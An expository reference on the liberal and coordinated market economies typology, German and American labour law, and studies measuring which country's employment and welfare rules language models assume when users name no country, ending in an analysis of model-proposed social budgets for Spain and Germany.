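# Which institutional model of the economy language models treat as the default

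## Liberal and coordinated market economies, and what a model's default is

Comparative political economy studies how economic institutions differ between countries and how those differences affect wages, jobs, firms and growth. One of its best-known distinctions is between liberal market economies (LMEs), such as the United States and the United Kingdom, and coordinated market economies (CMEs), such as Germany and Austria. Firms in LMEs coordinate mainly through competitive markets and contracts, while firms in CMEs also coordinate through employer associations, unions, long-term finance and works councils. Works councils are bodies of elected employee representatives with legal rights to information, consultation and a share in some decisions.

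People ask language models many questions whose answers depend on the kind of economy they live in, such as how much notice an employer must give, who sits on a company's board and who pays the wages of someone who is ill. Users often don't name their country, so the model has to ask for it, compare several countries or pick one. If it regularly picks the American arrangement, or presents the German one as unusual, it treats one institutional model of the economy as the default. No published experiment appears to have tested for this using the distinction between liberal and coordinated market economies, so the evidence has to come from studies of related questions. Interpreting those studies requires a fairly exact idea of what the distinction covers.

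### How firms coordinate

The distinction comes from a 2001 book by two political economists and their collaborators. Hall and Soskice, in *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism*, its opening chapter, start from an old dispute. Some scholars regard national differences as deviations from best practice, which will fade as the laggards catch up. Others see durable choices about what kind of society to have. Hall and Soskice lean towards durability, and they look for its source in the firm. A firm depends on other people's cooperation, and each of those relationships can go wrong, because either side can hold back effort or information, or exploit a commitment the other has already made. They pick out five spheres in which firms have to solve this problem:

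- industrial relations, where firms bargain over pay and conditions with their workforce, with unions and alongside other employers;
- vocational training and education, where firms need skilled people and workers have to decide which skills are worth years of effort;
- corporate governance, where firms look for finance and investors look for some assurance of a return;
- relations with other firms, including suppliers, clients and partners in research or standard-setting;
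- relations with the firm's own employees, who know things about the work that managers do not and can keep them to themselves.

In an LME, firms handle all five mostly through management hierarchy and arm's-length contracts, responding to prices. CME firms also use markets and hierarchies, but they rely more on open-ended agreements, networks in which inside information circulates, and organisations that can monitor members and punish those who cheat. Apprenticeships show why such organisations matter. A firm that trains an apprentice risks losing the trained worker to a rival that paid nothing for the training, and the apprentice risks learning a trade nobody wants. German employer associations and unions reduce both risks by negotiating skill categories for the whole industry and pressing large firms to take on their share of trainees.

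Hall and Soskice argue that these solutions come in sets. They call two institutions complementary if the presence of one raises the returns from the other. For example, a German manufacturer can keep its staff through a recession if its investors have inside knowledge of the firm and do not insist on good quarterly results. Since the jobs are fairly secure, workers can sensibly spend years on skills that are worth little elsewhere, and the firm gets a workforce able to improve complicated products step by step. Industry-wide wages support this arrangement by leaving rivals little room to outbid the firm for trained workers. An American firm's access to capital, by contrast, depends on published earnings and its share price, so it needs to be able to cut costs fast. Workers who know this invest in general skills they can use at other firms, and employers have little reason to pay for long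 apprenticeships.

Hall and Soskice cite data from the economist Michael Knetter on how exporters responded when their currency rose. British firms tended to pass the increase on to foreign customers and protect their profits, while German firms held prices and protected their market share. This fits their account, in which British firms have less patient investors and can shed workers more easily than German firms. But the evidence covers only one shock and two countries, and other differences between British and German exports could produce a similar pattern.

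Moving a single institution from one type of economy to the other can also be hard. *Collective Bargaining in Germany* (Bellmann, Dustmann and Fitzenberger, 2026) describes how Volkswagen wanted a German-style works council at its plant in Chattanooga, Tennessee, and tried to set one up in 2014. American law required union representation for such a council, and the workers voted against the union amid opposition from business groups and Republican politicians.

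Hall and Soskice class six of the larger OECD countries as liberal: the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Ireland. They class ten as coordinated: Germany, Japan, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland and Austria. They leave France, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece and Turkey in "more ambiguous positions" and suggest that these may form a separate Mediterranean type. As support, they plot OECD countries by stock market size and strictness of employment protection, and the two groups fall into different corners. The types are poles of a spectrum, and countries at the same pole can differ a good deal. German firms cooperate within an industry, whereas Japanese firms compete hard within an industry and cooperate inside families of companies that span several industries.

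### The United States and Germany compared

The two countries Hall and Soskice use as their main cases are also the clearest comparison for testing a language model, because many everyday questions have opposite answers under their laws.

American employment is "at will" in every state except Montana. Unless a contract provides otherwise, an employer may dismiss an employee at any time and for any reason that discrimination law and similar statutes do not forbid. German law requires a reason related to the employee's person, the employee's conduct or urgent operational needs, but only if the employee has worked for more than six months at an employer of more than ten people, according to *Dismissals and Termination of Employment in Germany*, a guide by the law firm CMS. Pinsent Masons' *Dismissal procedure in Germany* explains that an employer needs no particular reason during the first six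 months. On this point, a small German employer, such as a café with six staff, is closer to an American employer than to a large German one.

German employment law is also changing. On 18 November 2026 the cabinet adopted a bill that would let courts dissolve top earners' contracts in return for severance pay, without the special grounds now required. According to *Kündigungsschutzreform* (2026), a briefing for employers, a twelve-month transition means the change could take effect in 2028 at the earliest. The same cabinet decision would allow fixed-term contracts of up to four years, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Änderungen beim Arbeitsrecht* (2026). Parliament still has to pass the package, which the government wants in force early in 2027. Wenckebach (2026), in *Reformpaket*, attacks the package as the business lobby's wish list. Anyone who marks a model's answers against German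 law therefore needs to date the answer key.

The two countries differ more in pay bargaining than in dismissal. German unions and employer associations negotiate pay and conditions for a whole industry, which is called sectoral bargaining. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining coverage rates in Member States with a national minimum wage* reproduces OECD data showing that collective agreements covered 49.0 percent of German employees in 2024. Bellmann and colleagues put the American share at about one in ten. The OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage* reports an average of 33.6 percent across the OECD, down from 47 percent in 1985.

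Collective agreement coverage in Germany depends on how employers organise rather than on high union membership. Only 13 percent of German employees belonged to a union in 2024. Strictly, an agreement binds an employment relationship only if the worker is in the union and the firm is in the employer association, but in practice member firms apply it to all their employees. An answer that looks only at union membership will therefore miss most of the difference between the two systems.

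German and American law differ on sick pay. Germany's act on continued pay, the Entgeltfortzahlungsgesetz, has long required employers to pay full wages for up to six weeks of illness once an employee has four weeks of service. The health insurer then pays a lower rate. American federal law does not generally require private employers to provide paid sick leave. The Family and Medical Leave Act gives up to twelve weeks of unpaid leave, and only to people with a year's service at an employer with at least 50 workers. Some states and cities have added paid leave, so speaking of one "American rule" is a simplification. In Germany, a reform package that Chancellor Friedrich Merz outlined in July 2026 would require a doctor's note from the start of an illness, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Germany looks to ban calling in sick, would require doctors’ notes immediately* (2026).

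Vocational training systems can't be compared by a single threshold. A German apprentice divides the week between a firm and a vocational school and earns a qualification that the whole industry recognises. In the American system, as Hall and Soskice describe it, schools and colleges teach general skills, and firms then add in-house training in marketable skills. A teenager who asks a chatbot how to become an industrial mechanic should get quite different advice in Stuttgart and in Detroit.

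The German model looks strangest from outside in its company boards. Codetermination is the legal right of employees to seats on company boards or to a say through works councils. In German companies with more than 500 employees, workers' representatives hold a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Above 2,000 employees they hold half, but the chair has a casting vote, and the shareholders' side can choose the chair if the two sides disagree. Employees may elect a works council in any establishment with at least five permanent staff, though many never do. Bellmann and colleagues found that in 2010 only 13 percent of full-time workers in the lowest tenth of the wage distribution had a works council at their firm, against 78 percent in the highest tenth, and the share in the lowest tenth was the same in 2021. In American companies, shareholders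 elect the whole board, and no law reserves a seat for employees.

### Why the distinction is not left against right

The distinction between liberal and coordinated market economies does not match the one between right and left, as the minimum wage shows. The United States has had a federal minimum wage since 1938. Germany introduced a general one only in 2015, after sectoral bargaining had become much weaker in low-paid work. Sweden and Denmark, where more than 60 percent of workers belong to unions according to the OECD, have none. Their unions have tended to resist one because they think that wages are for unions and employers to settle and that a statutory floor would weaken both. So a language model that recommends raising the minimum wage takes a left-of-centre position in American politics, but it is recommending a policy that the most unionised coordinated economies do not have.

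Employers have their own reasons to like coordination. Industry-wide agreements limit poaching and can restrain wages, and Bellmann and colleagues report that firms typically do not oppose works councils, because the councils help align company policy with the workforce. A liberal market economy can also run a large public service, as Britain does with its mainly tax-funded National Health Service, while Switzerland, which is classed as a coordinated market economy, requires residents to buy health insurance from competing private insurers.

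Hall and Soskice also decline to rank the two types. In their tables for 1985 to 1998, the liberal economies grew faster on average, at 3.2 percent a year against 2.3, and the coordinated ones had lower unemployment, at 6.1 percent against 8.9. In the 1960s the coordinated economies grew faster. They also had more equal incomes and shorter working hours, according to Hall and Soskice. The distinction between the two types is therefore correlated with left and right, and a model with egalitarian leanings may well prefer German institutions for that reason. But a left-right questionnaire does not measure which institutions the model treats as the default.

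### Criticisms of the typology

Scholars have argued about the 2001 book for twenty-five years. Hall (2015) wrote in *Varieties of Capitalism* that many debates in the field still revolved around the 2001 framework, which is stronger evidence of its influence than of its accuracy.

One criticism of Hall and Soskice's scheme is that two categories are too few. Gøsta Esping-Andersen's *The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism* (1990) had already sorted rich countries into three groups by how they protect people who cannot earn a living from work. Liberal regimes such as the American one give modest and often means-tested help. Conservative regimes such as the German one tie insurance to a person's job and earnings, and social democratic regimes such as the Swedish one pay generous benefits to everybody. Hall and Soskice put Germany and Sweden in the same category, but Esping-Andersen separates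 them. The usual reply is that the two schemes classify different things, which seems fair but incomplete. Esping-Andersen's types are of little use for classifying company boards. But there is no single CME answer on parental leave or pensions, so a test of language models on those topics has to name Germany or Sweden.

In 2003 the French economist Bruno Amable found five types: market-based, social democratic, continental European, Mediterranean and Asian. His groups fit actual countries better, since they separate Japan from Germany and include a type for Spain and Italy. Defenders of the two-type scheme reply that it derives its types from one principle, how firms coordinate, and can therefore be used to predict which institutions should occur together, whereas clusters drawn from the data mainly describe existing economies. Hall and Gingerich tested this prediction statistically in *Varieties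 of Capitalism and Institutional Complementarities in the Political Economy*. They built indices of coordination for the OECD economies and found that countries which coordinate in labour relations tend to do so in corporate governance as well. This supports the idea that institutions occur in sets, but it does not show that there are exactly two sets. Single indicators are also a poor way to classify countries. In Eurofound's table, collective agreements cover 98 percent of employees in France and 92.1 percent in Spain, about twice the German share, although both countries are ambiguous cases.

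A newer school, growth-model theory, objects to the starting point. Lucio Baccaro and Jonas Pontusson argued in 2016 that the important question is where demand comes from. Before the financial crisis, Germany grew through exports, Britain through household consumption that rested partly on debt, and Sweden through both exports and consumption. On this view, German wage restraint looks less like a solution to a coordination problem and more like a way to hold down exporters' costs that also limits domestic spending. The objection has force as macroeconomics but matters less for the study of language models, because a user who asks about dismissal or board seats needs to know the rules in force, and those rules are the same whichever theory best explains growth.

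The hardest criticism concerns change over time. *E Pluribus Unum* (Streeck, 2010) argues for studying the dynamics that capitalist countries share, above all their drift towards freer markets, instead of the static differences between them. There is plenty of evidence for this view in Germany. Bellmann and colleagues report that collective agreements covered 68 percent of employees in 2000 and 49 percent in 2023, and that in the private sector the share had fallen to 35 percent. The best reply is their finding that about half of the establishments outside any agreement say they align their wages with the industry's agreement anyway, which they call orientation. Counting those firms raises the private-sector figure from 35 to 60 percent. However, these firms are free to ignore the next pay rise, and they pay less than firms that have formally signed up, so orientation only partly offsets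 the decline. A description of Germany that was accurate in 2001 would mislead a worker in a small service firm today, but German coverage is still far above the American figure.

China fits neither type. Hall and Soskice confined themselves to developed economies, adding in a footnote that the approach should have some relevance elsewhere. In China the state owns many of the largest firms, the Communist Party has committees inside private ones, and the only legal unions belong to a single official federation. This is neither arm's-length contracting nor bargaining between independent associations, so it would be a mistake to call China a coordinated market economy just because its economy is "coordinated". An answer that assumes Chinese institutions needs its own category.

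The distinction between liberal and coordinated market economies is still useful for a limited purpose. It describes two coherent sets of rules, each with a large, well-documented country that fits it closely, and it allows definite right and wrong answers to questions about dismissal, bargaining and boards. It is a poor theory of the whole world, and it becomes weaker the less a question has to do with the firm.

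### Language and institutional model

English is the main language of public life in all six liberal economies and in none of the ten coordinated ones. This overlap matters little to political economists but a great deal to anyone who studies language models. It arose because the liberal group consists of Britain and countries it once ruled, which inherited English legal traditions along with the language.

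If a model answers an English question about firing an employee with at-will employment, it may be making a reasonable guess about where people who write in English live. It may equally be treating American institutions as normal wherever the user lives. Asking in German does not separate these explanations, because Germany, Austria and Switzerland are all classed as coordinated, and a reply with German rules would again fit both. French is the language least tied to one type of economy, with large groups of native speakers in liberal Canada, in coordinated Belgium and Switzerland, and in France, which belongs to neither type. A test therefore has to vary the language and the named country separately.

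Writing in English is weak evidence of where a user lives. Many Dutch engineers and Swedish managers work in English, and some will ask a chatbot in English about an employment contract under Dutch or Swedish law. For these users, the reasonable guess that they live in an English-speaking country is wrong.

### Three senses of "default"

The word "default" covers three different things, which one example can distinguish. A manager writes, "Our company has 200 employees and has to cut 30 jobs. How should we go about it?" This is an underspecified prompt because the right answer depends on the country, which the manager does not name.

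The assumed institutions are the national rules and bodies that an answer relies on when the question doesn't specify them. If a manager asks how to lay off thirty people at one site, an answer based on American federal law can be short, because the statute requiring sixty days' notice of mass layoffs applies only when a site loses at least 50 jobs. The main advice will concern discrimination claims and severance agreements. In Germany, if all thirty leave within a month, the employer has to notify the employment agency beforehand, hear the works council (where there is one) before each dismissal, and choose among comparable employees by length of service, age, dependants and severe disability. A manager in Munich who followed the American answer could lose a court case to each of the thirty employees.

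An answer's framing depends on which arrangement it describes as normal and which as an exception. One answer might tell a manager that employers can usually decide on redundancies alone, although some countries, such as Germany, require consultation. Another might describe consultation as the usual duty and mention the United States as an exception. Both could list the same rules, but the second is nearer the truth for rich countries. European Union law requires consultation on collective redundancies in every member state, including Ireland, a liberal market economy. Britain, another liberal market economy, requires it from 20 redundancies at one establishment. A model that treats consultation as the exception may therefore have learned the practice of the United States in particular, rather than that of liberal economies in general.

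A model's policy lean is the arrangement or outcome it recommends or rates higher. If the manager asks how to make the cuts, the model might recommend acting quickly and paying decent severance, or shortening everyone's hours first and negotiating the rest with staff representatives. A firm in either country could legally do either, so the advice is about which is better, and it can be foolish without being wrong about the law.

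A model's default can differ across these three senses. A model might assume that American law applies and present it as the normal case, yet still urge the manager to consult the staff. Another might praise codetermination whenever the subject comes up, yet give a user in Vienna the dismissal rules of Texas. Measuring what models recommend therefore doesn't establish what they assume, or vice versa. Some answers have no default in the first sense, because the model asks which country applies, compares several or stays general. The commitment rate is the share of answers that adopt one institutional model, and a finding that "most answers were American" is hard to interpret without it.

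Any of these kinds of default can arise at several stages of training. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Preference tuning comes later and makes the model more likely to give answers that human or AI raters prefer. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of German labour-court rulings.

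## Whose labour and welfare rules chatbots supply when no country is named

The most direct evidence of which institutions chatbots assume is an audit of their answers about public rules and services, *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026). Wang and Suresh gave seven language models sixty short prompts that name no country and recorded which country's system each answer described.

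The prompts are bare phrases, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "The public pension system for retirees". Wang and Suresh chose the topics from legal-help datasets and international frameworks, then removed every country name, statute and named agency. Ten of the sixty prompts concern work and social security: working hours, the minimum wage, workplace safety, employment contracts and dismissal, unemployment insurance, pensions, social assistance, disability benefits, leave, and unions. The others cover topics such as taxes, health care, schools, courts and data protection.

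Four of the models come from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). Each model received every prompt in English and in Chinese, under three conditions: no added system prompt, a system prompt asking for a direct and concise answer from "a helpful assistant", and one demanding a "single best response". An annotator fluent in both languages labelled each of the 2,520 answers with the country whose framework it mainly used, without knowing which model had written it. The annotator labelled answers "multiple" if they named two or more countries without settling on one, and "generic" if they pointed to no particular country. An answer could count as American without mentioning the United States, for instance if it referred to the Internal Revenue Service.

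The table gives results for two of the conditions as percentages of answers. The "helpful" prompt changed the share of English-language answers that gave American rules by less than three percentage points.

| System prompt | Developers | Input | US | China | Other single | Multiple | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | American | English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| None | American | Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 48.8 |
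| None | Chinese | English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 1.7 | 61.1 | 13.3 |
| None | Chinese | Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 0.6 | 18.9 | 17.8 |
| One answer | American | English | 69.6 | 0.8 | 21.2 | 0.8 | 7.5 |
| One answer | American | Chinese | 0.0 | 58.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 39.6 |
| One answer | Chinese | English | 81.1 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| One answer | Chinese | Chinese | 5.6 | 46.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 47.2 |

With no added prompt, the American models answering in English chose a country only about 30 percent of the time, and about 96 percent of those answers described the United States. The language of the prompt mattered more than the developer's nationality. Chinese-developed models answering in English described American rules about twice as often as Chinese rules, and American models answering in Chinese almost never described American rules.

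When the system prompt demanded a single answer, the seven models together gave an American framework for 74.5 percent of English inputs and a Chinese framework for 53.3 percent of Chinese inputs. These results show which country comes first but not by how wide a margin, because allowing only one answer can exaggerate a model's preference. For example, if a model estimates that 60 percent of people who write in English live in the United States, American law is the answer most likely to fit each user, so the model could give it 100 percent of the time.

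Models told to give one answer did not always choose a country. In Chinese, the Chinese-developed models described China's rules less often with this instruction than without it, and the generic share of their answers rose from 17.8 to 47.2 percent. Wang and Suresh report only the average commitment across both languages, which rises from 44.4 to 71.7 percent for these models and so obscures the fall in Chinese. Apparently a model can meet a request for one answer by stating one general principle.

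### The language gap and the reliability of the labels

Wang and Suresh measure the effect of input language with two gaps. The China gap is the share of Chinese-input answers that use a Chinese framework minus the share of English-input answers that do. The US gap is the share of English-input answers that use an American framework minus the share of Chinese-input answers that do. For the Chinese-developed models with no added prompt, the China gap is 61.7 − 7.8 = 53.9 percentage points and the US gap is 16.1 − 1.1 = 15.0 points.

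Both gaps were positive for all seven models in all three conditions. If each model were equally likely to show a positive or a negative gap, all seven would be positive once in 128 tries, although two of the models are from the Qwen family and so are hardly independent. Wang and Suresh also recomputed the gaps 5,000 times on randomly redrawn sets of models and prompts. This gave a 95 percent interval of 5.6 to 24.4 points for the 15-point gap, so its direction is much better established than its size.

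The gap measures how much the language changes the answer. A model that described American law in every answer, whatever the language, would have a US gap of zero, even though American law was its default. Only the raw shares in the table show which rules a model defaults to.

To check the labels, a second bilingual coder relabelled 150 answers drawn from every combination of model, language and condition. The two coders agreed on 125 (83.3 percent). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.78. For the simpler question of whether an answer committed to a single jurisdiction, it was 0.72. This level of agreement is good enough to trust gaps of 15 or 50 points, but a difference of two or three points in the commitment rate could come from the coding.

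### American or liberal?

The audit's two languages, English and Chinese, are poorly suited to comparing liberal and coordinated market economies. English is the main language of all the liberal economies, and China fits neither type. Wang and Suresh tested no language of a coordinated economy, so their results cannot show whether a German or Japanese prompt would lead chatbots to describe coordinated institutions.

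The English results do not separate "American" from "liberal" either. The label for other single jurisdictions groups the United Kingdom with the European Union and India, and it covers 21.2 percent of the American models' English answers when they had to give a single answer. The share of all these English answers that relied on a liberal economy's institutions could therefore be anywhere from 69.6 percent, if none of the answers under that label described a liberal economy, to 90.8 percent, if all of them described British rules.

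The difference matters because American employment law is unusual even among liberal economies, on more than redundancy consultation. The other five all guarantee paid annual leave by statute, while American federal law guarantees none. Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand let employees challenge an unfair dismissal, whereas most American workers are employed at will. An American answer on either subject would mislead an office worker in London as well as one in Hamburg. American and British unions, however, both bargain mainly with single employers that recognise them, so an answer about collective bargaining that treats this as normal could reflect either country.

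The prompts also contain unintended clues about the country. They use the American spelling "labor", and one asks about "labor unions", which a British writer would call trade unions. The Chinese versions use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and one uses the mainland's official term for administrative reconsideration, a procedure for contesting an agency's decision. A model can reasonably infer a country from such clues, so some of the language gap may come from the spelling and vocabulary of these particular prompts.

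A general or comparative answer suits a prompt like "Employment contract rules and termination protections", but few people write to a chatbot in noun phrases. A worker is more likely to write, "My boss fired me yesterday and won't tell me why. Can he do that?" This puts more pressure on the model to give a definite answer, which could raise the commitment rate. But real messages also contain prices, job titles and names of benefits that reveal the country. It is hard to guess which effect would be larger, and Wang and Suresh describe the prompts as diagnostic probes, not a sample of what people ask.

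A generic answer can still treat one country's rules as the default. For example, it might say that employers and employees are normally free to end the relationship, subject to notice and anti-discrimination laws, and that some places have additional protections. A coder could reasonably label this answer generic because it names no country, agency or statute. But it describes roughly the American arrangement as normal and everything else as an addition. In this reference's terms, its framing is plainly liberal, even though a coder could not identify any assumed institutions. Over a third of the American models' English answers were generic when there was no added prompt, and nobody has coded them for framing.

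Wang and Suresh report results for all sixty prompts combined, without separate figures for the ten on work and social security. When they left out one subject area at a time, the gaps moved by only a few points, which suggests that the results for labour and welfare are not very different from the rest. None of the prompts covers company boards, works councils or apprenticeships, where liberal and coordinated economies differ most.

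### One prompt, three answers

One of the prompts, "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", shows what is at stake for a user.

An American answer would describe a joint federal and state unemployment insurance scheme that employers finance almost entirely through payroll taxes. Each state sets its own benefits, and most pay them for up to 26 weeks, though some stop well before that. Applicants must have lost their job through no fault of their own, so somebody who resigned without good cause usually gets nothing.

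A German answer would describe a national scheme run by the Federal Employment Agency, to which employers and employees contribute equally. Someone who has paid in for twelve of the past thirty months can normally claim 60 percent of previous net earnings, or 67 percent with children, for up to a year, or longer if they are older. Someone who resigns without good reason typically loses up to twelve weeks of benefit but keeps the claim. The answer should also mention short-time work, in which the agency replaces part of the pay employees lose when their firm cuts hours instead of jobs.

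Generous unemployment benefits encourage specialised skills, much as secure jobs do. In the 2001 volume that Hall and Soskice edited, Margarita Estevez-Abe, Torben Iversen and David Soskice argued that an unemployed specialist who receives them can afford to wait for a job that uses those skills.

A technician in Stuttgart who has just resigned and reads the American answer may conclude that there is no point in applying for unemployment benefit. The answer would also omit the German rule that employees must register as job-seekers three months before their job ends, or within three days of learning the date if they have less warning.

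A chatbot that scoped its answer properly would first say that the rules depend on the country and ask which one applies. If it gave any information before the user replied, it would cover what matters in almost any unemployment claim: how long the person has been insured, whether they resigned, where and how soon they must register, and how long payments last. It would give examples from more than one country. Denmark and Sweden would be useful because earnings-related insurance there is voluntary, and a worker must have joined an unemployment fund, often one with union ties, before losing the job.

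Wang and Suresh's scheme would give the German answer the same label as a British or an Indian one. It would label the scoped answer "multiple" if that answer named countries and "generic" if it didn't.

### Real questions and other languages

*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) avoids artificial prompts by using 3,077 English questions that people had really put to chatbots. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered them, and an AI judge marked each answer that fell back on American laws, institutions or norms although the question indicated no country. The judge's instructions list at-will employment as one such American default. The judge found these defaults in 9.13 percent of answers without web search and 13.13 percent with it. Only Gemini improved significantly with search.

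The 9 percent rate for *WildSEEK* is not directly comparable with Wang and Suresh's 29.2 percent, because all of Wang and Suresh's prompts depend on the country. Many *WildSEEK* questions do not, such as one about foods high in protein, and only 247 are about legal matters. The overall rate could therefore be low even if chatbots often answered questions about dismissal or sick pay wrongly.

The broadest evidence for languages other than English and Chinese is a benchmark of questions whose answers vary by country. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) put 44 such questions to 32 models in twelve languages, including German, French, Italian and Japanese but no Nordic language. Four of the questions concern work and welfare: the number of paid vacation days guaranteed by law, the length of parental leave, the hours in a working week and the retirement age. The rest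 concern things like emergency numbers, stop signs and national anthems.

A model that gives 21 as the legal drinking age in reply to a question in Indonesian may be using the American rule, but 21 is also the Indonesian one. To allow for such coincidences, Mor-Lan and colleagues calculated how often the American answer would be correct for a country where people speak the language of the question, and subtracted this from how often it appeared in the models' replies. Across the eleven languages other than English, the American answer was correct in 26 percent of cases and appeared in 50 percent of replies, an excess of 24 percentage points. The excess ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4.

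This seems to contradict Wang and Suresh, who found hardly any American answers to Chinese prompts. Most of the conflict comes from what each team counted. Mor-Lan and colleagues counted a reply if it presented the American answer as valid, even alongside others. In 17.5 percent of replies, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one without being asked, which Wang and Suresh would have labelled "multiple". American facts replaced local ones in only 6.5 percent. A German worker who asks about parental leave might find an unrequested line about the United States a nuisance, but could make a bad decision based on a reply that contains only American rules.

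The benchmark has no separate figure for labour questions. Mor-Lan and colleagues put paid vacation under law, where the American excess is 5 points, and retirement age under leisure and culture, where it is 7. They put parental leave and working hours in a large group about the state and the country, which also includes electric plugs and telephone codes and has an excess of 30 points.

They also compared countries that share a language. In English, the models favoured the United States, while Australia, New Zealand and South Africa appeared less often than they would in an even spread. In French, the models favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Across all the languages, the models tended to favour countries with more speakers. Australia and New Zealand are liberal market economies, so their low representation suggests that the English default is specifically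 American. This evidence is weak, because most of the questions have nothing to do with economic institutions.

Tests of legal knowledge usually specify the country, so they provide little German evidence about which rules models supply by default. *GPBam* (2026), a set of German public-law examinations, instructs the model to assume German law, and *LEXam* (2025) does the same for Swiss law. *CrossLex* (2026) includes labour law, but it tests whether models can keep Chinese, Canadian and German rules apart once the country is known.

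### Users who got another country's rules

Reports of chatbots giving advice for the wrong country are scattered and mostly come from people who give such advice for a living. CanadianSME's *AI Mistakes Accountants Are Fixing This Tax Season* includes a fairly specific one. Darren Lewis, an accountant in Oakville, Ontario, describes a business owner who was convinced that a tax-planning technique would work and showed the firm the prompt and the chatbot's reply. The guidance "clearly related to U.S. tax rules", and using it could have caused filing problems for a Canadian resident. The same article cites a survey in which 76 percent of 500 Canadian accountants and bookkeepers reported that clients use public AI tools for tax advice. Dext, which sells bookkeeping software, commissioned the survey. The most common errors listed in the survey concern business expenses, incorrect claims and personal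 tax planning, so it doesn't show how often chatbots apply the wrong country's rules.

British advisers have warned about AI tools supplying foreign law, but few cases are documented. Acas, the public advice service on workplace disputes, says in *Using AI* that AI tools may refer to laws or cases from outside the UK, and asks people to check their letters for them. Batten (2026), in *“AI said so” is no defence in an employment tribunal*, reports a similar warning from The HR Dept, a commercial network of personnel advisers, that contracts drafted with AI often contain Irish concepts and American ones such as at-will employment, which does not exist in UK law. The network sells contract reviews and cites no particular contract, but the mistake it describes is the one we would expect from the audits.

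The Chamber of Labour in Lower Austria, a statutory body that represents employees, says its advisers increasingly meet workers whose chatbot has mixed up German and Austrian employment law. The Local's *Why AI can give you the wrong advice about your employment rights* (2026) explains how the two differ. A German employer generally has to give notice in writing and, if the dismissal-protection act applies, needs a recognised reason. An ordinary dismissal in Austria generally requires neither, although employees may have grounds to contest it. Employees have three weeks to bring a claim in Germany but usually two in Austria, so an Austrian who relies on the German deadline and files in the third week could lose the case just for being late. The chamber advised almost 60,000 workers in the first half of 2026, but The Local does not report how many of them a chatbot had misled.

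Each of these errors stays within one type of economy, liberal or coordinated. Chatbots give Canadians and Britons American rules, and Austrians German ones. Except for the Irish concepts in British contracts, a larger country's rules displace those of a smaller one that shares its language, much as Mor-Lan and colleagues' results on population would suggest. These errors may be the hardest to notice because the vocabulary is familiar. A *Kündigung* is a dismissal in Vienna as well as in Berlin. A Dutch employee who receives American advice in English has more clues that something is wrong, and may discard it without telling anyone.

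The Austrian case also shows why recording only the type of economy an answer assumes isn't enough. Germany and Austria are both coordinated economies, so a coder who looked only at the type would mark the German deadline as a match for the Austrian worker. Austrian law is closer to American at-will employment than to German law on whether a dismissal needs a reason, so the same coder might mistake a correct Austrian answer for one that assumes a liberal economy.

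## How models divide a welfare budget for Spain and Germany

Naming the country in a prompt should stop a chatbot from giving an Austrian worker German deadlines, but it doesn't determine what the chatbot will recommend for Austria. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) studied such recommendations by asking four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. Because the prompt names the country, the experiment measures which policies the models favor and how they adapt to each country. It doesn't measure which institutions they assume when no country is named.

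The experiment ran in April 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4, some of which were already old by then. The system prompt gave each model the role of a public policy expert. The prompt then gave the size of the budget ($390 billion for Spain, $1.20 trillion for Germany), a short description of the country's problems, and a list of twelve spending areas with 72 sub-categories. Each model had to return percentages adding up to 100, with a reason for each item. Each model ran six times for each country, which produced 48 budgets.

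Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán compared these budgets with a rough European reference, based on OECD and Eurostat data, in which pensions and older people take 40 to 45 percent of social spending. The four models allocated an average of 15.3 percent to pensions and older people in Spain and 14.1 percent in Germany. Claude, which allocated the most, gave them 25.6 percent in Spain, while GPT-4o gave them 7.9 percent. Housing received about four times its reference share, and employment about twice its share.

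The 15.3 percent share of the Spanish budget comes to about $60 billion. Spain actually spends about 12.6 percent of GDP on pensions, or about $189 billion using the prompt's figures. Cutting pensions from $189 billion to $60 billion would break promises to people who have already retired.

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that language models learn from their training data to mirror public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment are prominent and pensions are not. But the study's prompts mentioned a housing crisis and youth unemployment in Spain, and housing shortages in Germany. An adviser who is told about a housing crisis and asked to propose a budget will probably put money into housing, whatever the adviser has read before.

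### What the reference budget leaves out

The twelve areas include education, justice and the environment, none of which is among the categories in Eurostat's *Social protection statistics* (2025). Eurostat divides social protection into sickness and health care, disability, old age, survivors, family, unemployment, housing and social exclusion. The models therefore had to allocate part of the welfare budget to education, while the reference shares come from a budget that excludes it.

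A fairer comparison uses only the five areas that appear in both budgets and rescales each set to total 100. The table does this with the four-model averages for Spain and the midpoints of the reference ranges. Its first column shows what each area would receive if a model spread the money evenly over the 72 sub-categories.

| Area | Even spread | Models | Reference | Models, rescaled | Reference, rescaled |
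|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 6.9 | 15.3 | 42.5 | 25.6 | 49.1 |
| Health | 15.3 | 18.6 | 27.5 | 31.2 | 31.8 |
| Children and family | 8.3 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| Employment | 9.7 | 11.2 | 5.5 | 18.8 | 6.4 |
| Housing | 9.7 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 14.6 | 2.3 |
| Total | 50.0 | 59.7 | 86.5 | 100 | 100 |

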